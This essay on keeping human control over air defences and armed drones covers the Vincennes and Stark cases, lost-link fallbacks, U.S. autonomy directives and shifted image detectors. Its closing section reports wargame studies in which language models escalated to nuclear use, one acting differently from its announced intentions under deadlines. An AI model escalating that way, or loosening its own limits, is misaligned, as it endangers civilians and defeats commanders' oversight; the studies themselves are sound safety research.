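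Posture also affects *p*. Suppose a contact flies straight at the ship and ignores the radio, and attackers do this 50 times as often as innocent aircraft. If one contact in 1,000 is hostile, this behaviour raises *p* to about 5 per cent. If one in ten is hostile, *p* rises to about 85 per cent. If missing an attacker and destroying an airliner are equally bad, a captain should hold fire in the first case and shoot in the second, even though the radar data are identical. Shooting in the first case would make sense only if missing an attacker were about twenty times as bad as destroying an airliner.

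The law adds duties that this sum leaves out, including precautions to protect civilians. But the sum shows why a sensible commander changes the settings when war comes, and why keeping the wartime settings afterwards is dangerous. Whoever writes an automatic rule builds in an estimate of how many contacts are hostile, and the rule keeps using that estimate after the enemy aircraft have left and the airliners have returned.

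The captain of the Vincennes had reasons for a high estimate of the threat. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. In their comments, the reviewers gave no equally firm figure for airliners, although few airlines had rerouted their flights.

Concern for their careers may also have made officers more willing to fire. The Stark's captain and weapons officer left the Navy after the investigation. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crist sent the air-defense coordinator a private letter of censure, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn. An officer who compared the two cases could conclude that holding fire was riskier for his career, although the cases differ in many ways and the reviewers judged that the Vincennes's captain had acted reasonably on what he knew.

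### Weapons control status as a scheme for autonomous weapons

*Machines Under Command*, a 2026 opinion essay in The American Mind, proposes governing autonomous weapons with the weapons control statuses hold, tight and free. The responsible commander would set the status, and military doctrine would limit the choice according to how hard it is to tell targets from civilians. In a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, where the essay assumes little civilian traffic, an anti-ship system might operate under weapons tight or free. A system in central Tehran would operate under weapons hold, with a person authorising each engagement.

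The proposal uses vocabulary that commanders already know, and a status has "a name and an owner", so people would know whom to hold responsible. U.S. practice also supports the idea that surroundings should limit a machine's authority. Work gives the example of CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. The risk of hitting the wrong thing was very low because the mine ignored surface ships and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that searched for missile launchers on land, passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Officials worried that this risk grew with the size of the search area and the length of the mission.

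The Stark is a harder test because its crew had correctly identified the aircraft as Iraqi, and Iraq was neither an ally nor a declared enemy. A machine under weapons tight would have held its fire unless someone had labelled all Iraqi fighters hostile. Under weapons free, it could have shot at any of them, including those that were only passing. Human crews rely on self-defence in such cases, since even weapons hold allows it. For a machine, someone has to define self-defence in advance, which brings back the problem of hostile intent.

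The essay's discussion of Tehran leaves this out. It treats weapons hold as requiring human approval for each engagement, although its own definition permits fire in self-defence. An armed robot in a crowded street could therefore shoot back without approval. Doctrine could remove that permission from unmanned machines, on the grounds that losing a robot is better than killing a bystander. Soldiers relying on the robot for cover might object, and the three statuses provide no way to resolve the disagreement.

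The categories fit ground targets poorly for another reason. Friendly aircraft carry transponders and follow agreed routes, so "not positively identified as friendly" is a workable test in the air, although Patriot batteries still shot down allied aircraft in 2003. On the ground, a farmer will never be identified as a friendly unit, so weapons free, read literally, permits firing on him. The Army's definition avoids this by making compliance with the law of armed conflict part of the status, but the essay's shorter version omits that requirement. A status also applies to an area for a period, so it doesn't change when a fighter drops his rifle and surrenders, even though he gains protection at that moment.

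Sorting places by how crowded they are helps only up to a point. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins its case for human judgment with a 27-hour firefight in the Afghan mountains, where Ramos's Ranger platoon had landed on a high ridge in darkness. A ridge is much emptier than a city street, but the people on it can still be hard to tell apart. The example doesn't prove that people do better than machines. Work cites an analysis in which mistaken identification, mostly by human operators, caused about half of the civilian casualties that U.S. forces inflicted in Afghanistan.

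Clear rules also do not guarantee that forces will identify a target correctly. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the U.S. Army's research laboratory, cite the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people. The forces had ROE but did not follow them correctly and failed to identify the target before striking.

The Taiwan Strait example also depends on civilian ships staying away. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* makes a similar assumption when it suggests that a commander might order machines to "identify and destroy targets" in an area with no civilian presence. But in the Gulf in 1988, airlines kept flying through a war zone despite published warnings. A commander would need someone to keep checking for civilians, and would need to tighten the status if any appeared.

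Weapons control status would work better for autonomous weapons as an upper limit on when a machine may fire than as a complete instruction. For example, a status of "weapons tight" could forbid a machine to fire at anything unidentified, while separate settings fixed the target types, area, duration and degree of human approval.

### Putting the commander's intent into the software

Annett and Giordano, of the U.S. National Defense University, have proposed a more ambitious scheme called synthesized command, or SYNTHComm. In their 2025 version, systems that gather and sort intelligence would have considerable freedom, but a person would have to evaluate and approve any decision to designate or engage a target. Engineers would write the basic logic, commanders would set the limits of a mission, and supervisors in the field could override the system. An archive would record what the system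 did and what its operators entered. Annett and Giordano accepted that human approval would cause some delay, but argued that the delay could improve judgment.

Their emphasis had changed by 2026. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* calls the standard answer of requiring human approval for lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a request for approval reaches a person, they argue, software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving that person a narrow choice. They want engineers to build the commander's intent into the software from the start, as constraints and weights.

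Annett and Giordano borrow their mathematics from signal processing. A system's activity, A(f), consists of slow and fast components, where *f* stands for frequency. Slow components include the commander's intent and policy limits, and fast ones are reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component, and the result is the system's actual behaviour, S(f). If "applying" the weights means multiplying, then

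S(f) = W(f) × A(f).

With a weight of 1 on the slow components and 0.2 on the fast ones, the system would mostly keep to its plan. Raising the weight on the fast components would make it respond more to events around it.

The point about late approval is sound. On the invented battery's Friday, the crew could stop a launch, but the software had already chosen the label and started the countdown. The mathematics is less convincing. A ban on attacking hospitals should hold whatever else the system is weighing, so it should not be expressed as a weight, however strong. A weight on fast reactions also cannot separate good changes of plan from bad ones, and some of the most important information arrives fast. If a contact is identified as an airliner three seconds before launch, the system should change its plan immediately. A low weight would suppress that correction, and a high weight would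 let it through along with every hasty reaction to a false alarm.

The essay also uses S(f) inconsistently, for the system's behaviour in the text and for "supervisory constraints" in its diagram's caption. It reports no trial. SYNTHComm is best read as an argument for making more human choices early, which is prior control. Engineers could implement much of it with ordinary limits that an officer can read. The weights would be harder to check than a zone on a map, because few captains could tell whether a weight of 0.2 matches an order.

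### Who may change a setting

Neither scheme specifies who would notice when a setting remains in place after the order behind it has ended. A headquarters may cancel an order and assume that the crew has updated the console, while the crew may see a valid setting and assume that the order still stands. On the Stark, nothing made the captain and the watch compare their differing views of the ship's readiness.

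The simplest remedy is to store the order with the setting. The console would show who gave the order, when, which area it covers and when it expires, and would warn the crew before then. A crew could then see that it was relying on a six-hour-old permission. Expiry carries a risk, because a battery that dropped back to manual fire in the middle of a raid might fail as the Stark did. The commander therefore has to choose the replacement setting as carefully as the original, and the warning has to come early enough for someone to renew the order.

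Whoever has authority over an order should also have authority over the settings that implement it. Headquarters would fix the outer limits, the captain or battery commander would choose within them, and operators could make only the changes that officer had delegated to them. Vestner notes that ROE can force an officer to refer a decision to a superior when something unforeseen happens. He also reports a suggestion that AI might choose which ROE to apply. Software could reasonably propose a change, or tighten its own limits when a sensor fails, but it should not be able to loosen them, particularly since language models have escalated some simulated crises.

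Any crew member should be able to stop a launch. But checks should cover changes that restrict fire as well as those that allow more of it, because people can also die when a ship's defences are inactive, as they did on the Stark. A change that switches off a weapon or leaves its console unattended should alert the officer in charge at once.

The Army already has a model for confirming changes to these settings. Madison and colleagues describe the confirmation brief, in which subordinates repeat the mission and the commander's intent in their own words, and the back brief, in which they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission. Before a change takes effect, a console could similarly list the aircraft now on the screen that the new setting would allow the battery to attack, instead of asking "Are you sure?" If a charter flight appeared on that list, the crew would have a concrete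 reason to stop. A second person should confirm any change that widens the range of permitted targets or removes a human approval step.

The crew of the Vincennes had no time for such a procedure in the last minute before firing. Crews would have to complete most of it beforehand, by checking each package against recorded air traffic and agreeing which ones the captain may activate alone. An emergency change would then take one action. The system would automatically notify headquarters, and the change would expire after a short time.

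The record should include the old and new values, the order behind the change, the people who made and confirmed it, and what their screens showed. Both cases show why such a record is useful. The attack on the Stark took about four minutes from the fighter's turn to the first impact, and investigators, who relied partly on another ship's radio recordings, had to shift some times by a minute. Accounts still differ on the Phalanx. According to the investigation, it was on stand-by throughout, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report* says the crew put it on stand-by at about 9:08. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe first told the public that the airliner had been diving outside its normal corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts, but the ship's tapes had recorded a climb.

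## Deciding what a system may do when communications fail

A system's fallback behaviour is what it does when communications fail. In the hypothetical battery example, the enemy's jamming on Friday also switched on automatic fire because of the setting the crew had chosen. Someone has to choose a fallback for every machine that depends on a radio. A drone with no instructions for lost contact will still do something, even if it only flies straight on until its fuel runs out.

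Americans for Responsible Innovation, a U.S. advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that jamming is the strongest reason for autonomy and also shows its danger most clearly. Under jamming, a machine that can act alone may finish its mission, while a remote-controlled one would stop working. But nobody can recall the autonomous machine, so the risks of a mistaken attack and of escalation are also highest under jamming.

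### Which kinds of control survive a poor link

Take another invented example, an armed drone looking for mobile missile launchers in a valley while its operator sits 80 kilometres away.

A delayed link still delivers every message, but late. Suppose a picture takes *d* seconds to reach the operator, the operator needs *h* seconds to decide, and the order takes another *d* seconds to reach the drone. The operator can stop an attack only if 2*d* + *h* is less than the warning time the drone gives. If the drone gives fifteen seconds' warning and the operator needs ten seconds to decide, the delay each way must be less than two and a half seconds.

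Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for time-critical defensive systems. If messages took three seconds each way, an operator's objection would arrive after six seconds at the earliest, when the five seconds had already run out. To guarantee the operator five seconds to decide, the law would have to exclude transmission time from the minimum.

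When a drone's link is intermittent, the operator can approve a target, shrink the search area or end the mission only while connected. During the gaps, the drone works from its last instructions. The length of the longest gap matters more than the total time lost. A link that drops for ten seconds every minute and one that drops for ten minutes every hour are both down a sixth of the time, but only the ten-minute gap is long enough for a whole attack.

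A communications link can fail in only one direction. If the drone can receive but not transmit, the operator can still order it to stop, but can't see what it has found or tell whether the order arrived. The operator would also have to approve any particular target without seeing it. If the drone can transmit but not receive, the operator may watch an attack go wrong without being able to stop it. The drone's transmissions are still useful, because the operator can telephone a friendly unit in its path to warn them.

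After a full loss of contact, only prior control remains, unless somebody near the machine can reach a switch.

What the drone does when no message arrives matters as much as the quality of the link. If it needs approval for each attack, it holds fire. If it attacks unless somebody objects, it goes ahead, so a jammer can turn it into an autonomous weapon. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, U.S. targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. People can control such systems only if their objections can get through.

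Designers must also decide how long a silence has to last before it counts as a lost link. A one-second threshold will trigger the fallback whenever a hill briefly blocks the signal, but with a five-minute threshold, a drone that loses its link will behave for five minutes as though someone were still supervising it.

### Five fallback behaviours

Jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine, so a designer has to ask what an enemy would gain by triggering each fallback on purpose.

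| Fallback | Case for it | Main risk | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The force keeps the drone and nobody comes under unsupervised attack | The route home may cross busy airspace, and troops who relied on the drone lose its protection | An empty sky for as long as the jammer runs, and perhaps a drone to follow home |
| Wait by circling, hovering or stopping | A short outage costs little, and the mission can resume | Fuel runs low, and a circling drone is easy to shoot down | A stationary target |
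| Abort by breaking off the attack and, if necessary, landing or ditching | It ends an unsupervised attack soonest | The drone may come down on somebody, and a real attacker escapes | A cheap defence against every attack, and possibly the wreckage |
| Continue to a target a person has already chosen | It carries out a human decision in spite of the jamming | The situation may change on the way, or the drone may confuse the target with something similar | Time to move the target or put a decoy in its place, with no risk of a recall |
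| Search within set limits | It can find mobile targets that nobody could choose beforehand | The machine picks each target, and nobody can correct it | A weapon without a supervisor, which decoys may lure into a costly mistake |

No single rule for lost communications suits a whole mission. A drone that loses its link over a valley might circle for three minutes and then go home by a fixed route. If the link fails when the drone is already diving at a launcher, breaking off in the last two seconds might send it into the houses next door, so continuing could be safer. The operator needs to know beforehand which rule applies at each stage.

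A predictable fallback helps both sides. The drone's own force can clear the route home, but an enemy who has watched ten drones turn back can wait along it. Varying the route would make an ambush harder, but it would also make the drone harder for friendly air-defence crews to recognise. Commanders could vary details such as the height or the waiting point while keeping the rule about using force fixed.

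A system that loses contact should normally not be allowed to attack anything it couldn't attack before. There is a reasonable case for an exception when a launcher is unattended, because missiles and jamming often arrive together, and a launcher that becomes more cautious when jammed could fail when the town needs it most. But Friday's setting was wrong to tie automatic fire to the loss of contact with headquarters, because the battery was still in contact with its crew. They were sitting beside the launchers and could have approved each shot, at least until there were too many missiles for them to handle.

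### Fire Scout and CODE

A machine may fail to carry out even a sensible fallback. On 2 August 2010 a U.S. Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight from southern Maryland. Its software should have brought it back to the airfield, but the helicopter flew about 23 miles toward Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital before operators regained control and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software problem. The aircraft was unarmed and nobody was hurt.

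The Fire Scout was running ordinary programmed logic in peacetime, with no enemy interference, and it still did the wrong thing. A fallback often runs on the same computer as the functions it backs up, so one fault can disable both. Engineers can add a separate, simpler device that ends the flight if the aircraft reaches a set boundary, but ending a flight over a suburb may endanger more people than letting it continue.

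DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to keep drones working without contact in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). In trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2018 and 2019, groups of real and simulated drones started out under a human mission commander. When communications became poor or failed, the drones divided the tasks among themselves and kept to the commander's plan. DARPA reported that they also coped with simulated threats that appeared during the mission.

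CODE is evidence that drones can carry out a plan without communications under test conditions. Completing a mission doesn't show that the drones stayed under human control, which is harder to establish. Testers could partly assess this by showing the commander each of the drones' decisions afterwards and counting how many the commander would have refused.

### The lost-communications clause in U.S. policy

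Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, once dealt explicitly with lost communications links. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) did so in a single sentence, which the table gives in full and in order.

| Wording in 2012 | What it means |
|---|---|
| "Semi-autonomous weapon systems that are onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" | The clause covers armed drones and other uncrewed vehicles whose targets a person selects |
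| "must be designed such that, in the event of degraded or lost communications," | The duty falls on the design, and a poor link triggers it as well as a dead one |
| "the system does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" | The machine may not choose new targets and attack them |
| "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator." | It may still attack targets that a person chose before the link failed |

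Under the clause, the valley drone could return, wait, abort, or continue to a launcher its operator had picked, but it could not find and attack another one. The clause did not limit how old the operator's choice could be, so a choice made an hour earlier was as valid as one made a minute earlier.

The 2012 directive's rule on lost communications defined which semi-autonomous weapons could go through the ordinary approval process. It was not an absolute ban, because designers who wanted a drone to find and attack its own targets after losing contact could ask three senior officials for approval, once before formal development and again before fielding.

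The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier directive, omits the clause. Two detailed commentaries on the change don't mention the omission. One is *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text. The other, by Human Rights Watch (2023), criticises the deletion of different words, about losing control of a system to unauthorised parties.

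Other parts of the 2023 text impose some of the same limits as the clause. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive now adds that a general class, such as a model of tank, is not a "specific target group", so an operator can't select "all launchers of this type" before take-off and call every later attack semi-autonomous. A weapon with any autonomous mode, such as a drone designed to start choosing targets when jammed, also needs senior review unless it is exempt. The exemptions mostly cover supervised defence against objects rather than people.

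Both versions also require weapons to be designed to stop or get further input from an operator if they can't complete an engagement within their limits. The 2012 limits concerned time, and the 2023 version adds area and other constraints. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) treats the 2012 version of this rule as direct control by a person, as opposed to indirect control through careful design. When the rule applies and the weapon has no link, it can't ask for input and must stop. But losing the link doesn't trigger the rule if the weapon can still complete the engagement within its limits.

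The directive lost a plain design test in 2023. Under the old clause, an engineer had to show that a bad communications link would not lead a semi-autonomous drone to attack a new target. The new definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, and a drone that selects a target because of a software fault was not intended to do so. The directive requires designers to minimise failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications, but it says this means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which is more open to argument than the old clause.

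The 2023 text also made some weapons more dependent on a communications link. Scharre explains that the earlier exemption for supervised defensive weapons kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new exemption allows networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from its operators. They must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive doesn't specify what the weapon should do if jamming prevents this. The omission matters more for these weapons than for the valley drone because they already have permission to choose targets.

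Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and commentators often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that U.S. policy does not contain. The directive's categories are also in dispute, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in early September, so a new text may already have replaced the 2023 wording. Restoring the 2012 sentence, with a limit on how old a target selection may be, would be a small and useful change.

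### Limits and directives written in advance

Prior control over the valley drone starts with limits on area, target type and time, each of which reduces a different risk.

Limiting the search area and target type reduces the number of things the drone can mistake for a target. Suppose the valley has one civilian lorry for every two square kilometres, and the drone's model mistakes 2 per cent of lorries for launchers. In a search of 100 square kilometres, the drone can be expected to mislabel 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1 lorry. Cutting the area to 20 square kilometres reduces this to 0.2. If the drone may attack only launchers with a raised missile, and that halves the error rate, the figure falls to 0.1. However, the drone will miss launchers outside the smaller area and those with their missiles lowered.

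Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes making such decisions through a formal advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments to give or withhold if they later can't decide. In the military version, people with the necessary authority would decide in advance, with expert advice and without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do.

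Decision-makers would first have to prepare, through what Devitt calls advance control planning. They would work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. A simulation could slow down a fast system so that people could examine each of its choices, or speed up a slow one, such as an undersea surveillance vehicle that travels for weeks with too little happening to hold anyone's attention. After an incident, investigators could compare the directive with what the system did.

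For the valley drone, a directive might permit attacks only on launchers the operator has marked, inside a drawn boundary, until 2.20 p.m. It might require the drone to break off if it detects people within 200 metres, and to circle and then return after a minute without contact. It would also name the officer who accepted the remaining risk.

The medical comparison shows that people can make serious decisions in advance for a time when they can't be consulted. It is weaker as a source of permission, because a patient accepts risks to his own body, whereas the people in the valley haven't consented to anything. A doctor who finds a care directive unclear can also ask the family or a colleague what the patient would have wanted, but a jammed drone has no way to consult anyone. Devitt offers the idea as a framework and leaves others to settle the legal requirements and whether autonomous systems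 can be predictable enough.

### How quickly an authorisation goes out of date

Time limits deal with a separate problem, which is that the operator's information gets older. Say the operator approves an attack on a parked launcher at noon and the link fails at once. Something that would change the decision, such as a bus stopping beside the launcher, occurs on average once in 120 minutes. The chance that nothing of the kind has occurred after *t* minutes is

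P(t) = exp(−t/120).

| Minutes since approval | Chance that nothing relevant has changed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 95% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 60 | 61% |
| 120 | 37% |

A commander who wants to be 95 per cent sure that the approval still holds can let it run for −120 × ln(0.95), or about 6 minutes. A 99 per cent standard allows just over one minute. Under the 95 per cent standard, a drone that loses contact four minutes from the launcher could continue, but one 25 minutes away should turn back, because the probability that the approval still holds would have fallen to 81 per cent by the time it arrived.

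The formula assumes that the approval was right at noon and that the operator's picture was current. If the picture was three minutes old, half of the six minutes had passed before the link failed. The formula assumes that relevant events occur independently and at a steady average rate, which is doubtful on a road that fills up when school lets out. It also treats any change as permanent. If the bus drives off, the original decision may become right again, so the formula can be too pessimistic.

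The rate is also hard to estimate. If staff watched the valley for ten hours and saw five relevant events, they would estimate one every 120 minutes. With so few events, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one every 51 minutes to one every 370, so the time limit could be anything from less than 3 minutes to 19.

The weakest assumption is that losing the link is unrelated to events on the ground. An enemy who jams the valley may be about to move the launcher, or to drive something else into its place. In that case, changes are more likely just after contact fails than they were when staff counted them, so six minutes is too long.

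Sensors on the drone can extend the time limit. If half of the relevant changes are people arriving near the launcher, and the drone detects every arrival and breaks off, the changes it misses occur only once in 240 minutes. The 95 per cent limit then doubles to about 12 minutes. If the drone detects 80 per cent of arrivals, the limit is about 10 minutes. No camera can detect a ceasefire, so even very good sensors will miss some changes.

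An outdated approval doesn't always lead to harm, because the change may not matter at the moment of attack. But a force that uses 100 approvals right up to the 95 per cent limit should expect about five to be out of date. Whether that is tolerable depends on what is near the targets, so a commander might reasonably set a longer limit for a ship far out at sea than for a launcher beside a village.

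### Recall and the return of contact

An operator can't recall a weapon when the communications link has failed, but its permission to attack can still expire, because that needs only a working clock. If permission lapses unless the operator renews it, an enemy can end the mission by jamming the link for long enough. If permission continues until the operator cancels it, jamming stops the operator from calling off the attack. Expiry should be the normal choice for a weapon that travels towards its target, because it usually risks a wasted mission, whereas continuing permission usually risks a wrongful attack.

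Planners can also require a drone to confirm its order before attacking. The drone flies to a place with good reception, requests confirmation, and returns to base if it gets no answer. This takes time and may expose the drone to enemy fire. The check can't help once aborting the attack would do more harm than continuing, so operators should know when each weapon reaches that point.

When contact returns, the first messages to arrive may be the oldest. An attack order delayed by twenty minutes should not take effect just because it has arrived. The drone should check when each order expires, and process any order to stop before the rest.

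The operator also needs to catch up on what happened. Devitt suggests that a system's log could compress uneventful stretches and draw attention to changes, as the log of the uncrewed surveillance vessel Bluebottle does. The log would cover internal events, such as losing a sensor, and external ones, such as any use of force. The valley drone could report what it attacked, which limits it reached and which permissions have expired. The drone should stay in its fallback until the operator has read that report and renewed its orders.

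Suppose twenty drones reconnect at the same time and one operator needs thirty seconds to review each report. The last drone will wait ten minutes. If all of them resumed their missions immediately, most would be acting under a supervisor who didn't yet know what they had done.

When a link is restored, the orders sent over it may be forged by the enemy. A drone should require strong proof of the sender's identity before it accepts wider permissions. It can accept an order to stop on weaker proof, because a forged one usually does no more than end a mission. A battery defending a town needs stronger proof before it obeys an order to cease fire, since a forged one could leave the town open to attack.

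### Whether instructions given beforehand amount to control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues against asking for meaningful human control, which it says assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. It favours meaningful human command, based on mission command, the military practice in which a leader sets out the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. In the Australian doctrine the paper uses, command includes responsibility and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over part of what a subordinate organisation does.

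Mission command describes control during a communications failure better than the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do. A submarine captain who hears nothing from headquarters for a week is still under command. But Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command, and only three can be carried out before the link fails. A commander can establish intent, assign roles and fix constraints in advance, but cannot monitor progress once the link is lost. Mission command also relies on subordinates who notice when an order no longer serves its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet its principles, and for several they answer "Yes and No".

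Supporters of prior control can reply that people are already held responsible for actions they can't take back. An officer who fires an unguided shell can't control it in flight but is still responsible for where it lands. Supporters can add that prior control leaves time for careful reasoning, which Devitt argues people can't speed up to suit a fast engagement. An officer who has an afternoon to decide and a lawyer to consult may exercise more judgment than an operator who has a perfect communications link but only fifteen seconds.

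Critics answer that nobody can foresee enough. One of Devitt's own conditions supports them, because it makes a person blameworthy only if he could reasonably have foreseen the consequences of his decision. If the drone meets something nobody imagined, the officer who signed the directive can truthfully say he didn't expect it, which makes it harder to hold him responsible. Distribution shift makes this worse, because a commander may foresee the situation and still not foresee what the machine will do in it. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that distribution shift can lead a targeting model to give confident wrong answers that neither the model nor its operator can flag in time.

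A commander can't foresee every event, as the critics say, but he can foresee that some surprise will occur, and he can be held to account for sending the machine out with no margin for it. He also doesn't need to predict each event if the limits make even the machine's worst available choice tolerable. A drone that is limited to six minutes over an empty hillside and one launcher chosen by its operator can do limited damage if its software misjudges everything else. If the same drone has an hour over a town and permission to attack whatever it labels a launcher, the safety of the people below depends on judgments that no person has made. Prior control is real control in the first case, but in the second the commander has decided where and when the drone will attack and very little about whom.

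## Measuring how trained models respond to changed conditions

The valley drone uses a trained model to label a shape on the ground as a launcher, and no mode table can list everything that might change that label. The invented battery has 2,880 configurations, already a lot for a planner to check. But one colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels contains more than 1.2 million numbers, and the model's answer can depend on any of them.

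Training adjusts a model until its answers match the examples, but it doesn't specify which features should matter. If most of the launchers in the examples stood on gravel, the model may treat gravel as evidence of a launcher. In the same way, a deadline, the language of a question or the name of a country can change the advice of language models, which are starting to be used as advisers in defence work. Engineers discover such effects by changing the conditions and measuring how the model responds.

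### New surroundings and damaged sensors

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of research on image recognition, describes two kinds of distribution shift. In a semantic shift, the input includes a class of object that was not in the model's training data, such as a new type of drone. In a covariate shift, familiar objects appear under unfamiliar conditions, such as an airliner detected by a damaged radar. Damage to a camera's sensor can cause blur, noise and pixelation. Both kinds of shift can occur at once in war, because new enemy aircraft appear while smoke and damage degrade the picture.

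*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "brittleness" for a rapid loss of performance outside the training data, sometimes because of changes a person would consider irrelevant. In one example, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a less obvious example, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but do all their field tests and adjustments in temperate parts of Europe. Each adjustment improves the results there but could make the weapon worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes. Both examples are hypothetical, so they explain how a failure could happen but not how large it would be.

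### Landmine detectors moved from Italy to the United States

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) measured how a change of surroundings affects a related task, detecting landmines in photographs taken from drones and ground robots. The photographs show inert or replica mines of two types lying on the surface. The researchers trained 35 versions of detection software on pictures from Italy, then tested each on new Italian pictures and on pictures from the United States.

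All 35 scored lower on the American pictures, but by very different amounts. Three of them show the range:

| Detector | Mines found, Italy | Mines found, U.S. | Correct alarms, Italy | Correct alarms, U.S. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |

On an overall accuracy score from 0 to 1, YOLOv12-Small came first in Italy with 0.908 but fell to 0.470 in the United States. RF-DETR-Large fell only from 0.880 to 0.799. A buyer who saw only the Italian results would probably choose YOLOv12-Small, which also ran about 18 times as fast. Larger versions of the same software did not consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones.

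The results for D-FINE-XLarge are the most worrying for human control. For every 1,000 mines in the pictures, the model missed 236 in Italy and 639 in the United States. Its false alarms fell from about 75 to about 8. An operator who checked only the alarms would conclude that the software had improved after the move from Italy to the United States.

The experiment does not isolate a cause, because the terrain, vegetation, light, camera angle and appearance of the mines all changed together. It also shows how a faulty test can exaggerate a failure. The original dataset had the labels of the two mine types swapped in the American pictures. One family of detectors averaged 10 per cent on those pictures, but 35 per cent after the researchers corrected the labels and marked the same answers again. A military that finds a sudden drop in performance should therefore check the test labels before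 attributing it to the model.

### Why a confidence score may not help

Many recognition models attach a confidence score to each answer, and a designer might let a machine act only when the score is above 90 per cent. A common way to calculate it is a formula called softmax. The model gives each possible label *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the formula turns the raw scores into shares of 100 per cent:

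pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose the battery's software gives a contact raw scores of 4 for cruise missile, 1 for fighter and 0 for airliner. The formula turns these into 94 per cent for cruise missile. A second contact resembles none of the three, and its raw scores are −1, −4 and −5. Cruise missile still gets 94 per cent, because the formula uses only the differences between the scores, so the percentage does not show that every label fits badly.

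Engineers call a model calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. They check this on test data, so a model that is well calibrated on peacetime radar tracks may be overconfident once the radar is damaged. Lekhak and colleagues list calibration among the things to examine before anyone uses mine detectors in the field.

### Simulated nuclear crises

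In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of language models in military decisions by putting five models into a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases going as far as using nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games and newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two fictional nuclear powers faced each other, each led by a model. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

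Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. He counted any action at or above a certain level as tactical use. Strategic threats rank above that level, so the 95 per cent may include games in which a side only threatened. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

Deadlines strongly affected GPT-5.2's behaviour. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated time limit. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six games out of eight. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then on turn 19, just before the deadline, ordered several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited".

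The game then turned those strikes into full nuclear war through a rule that occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one. Payne had included the rule to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. It produced two of the three full nuclear wars in the tournament, and a model deliberately chose the third. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule in particular because so many headlines relied on the results. The rule matters less for the finding about deadlines, since GPT-5.2 had chosen nuclear strikes before the rule altered anything.

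A more serious weakness is that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, though he thinks the pattern is consistent enough to point to the deadline. The sample is also tiny, and the 17 per cent appears to represent one case in six. Playing the same scenario many times with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

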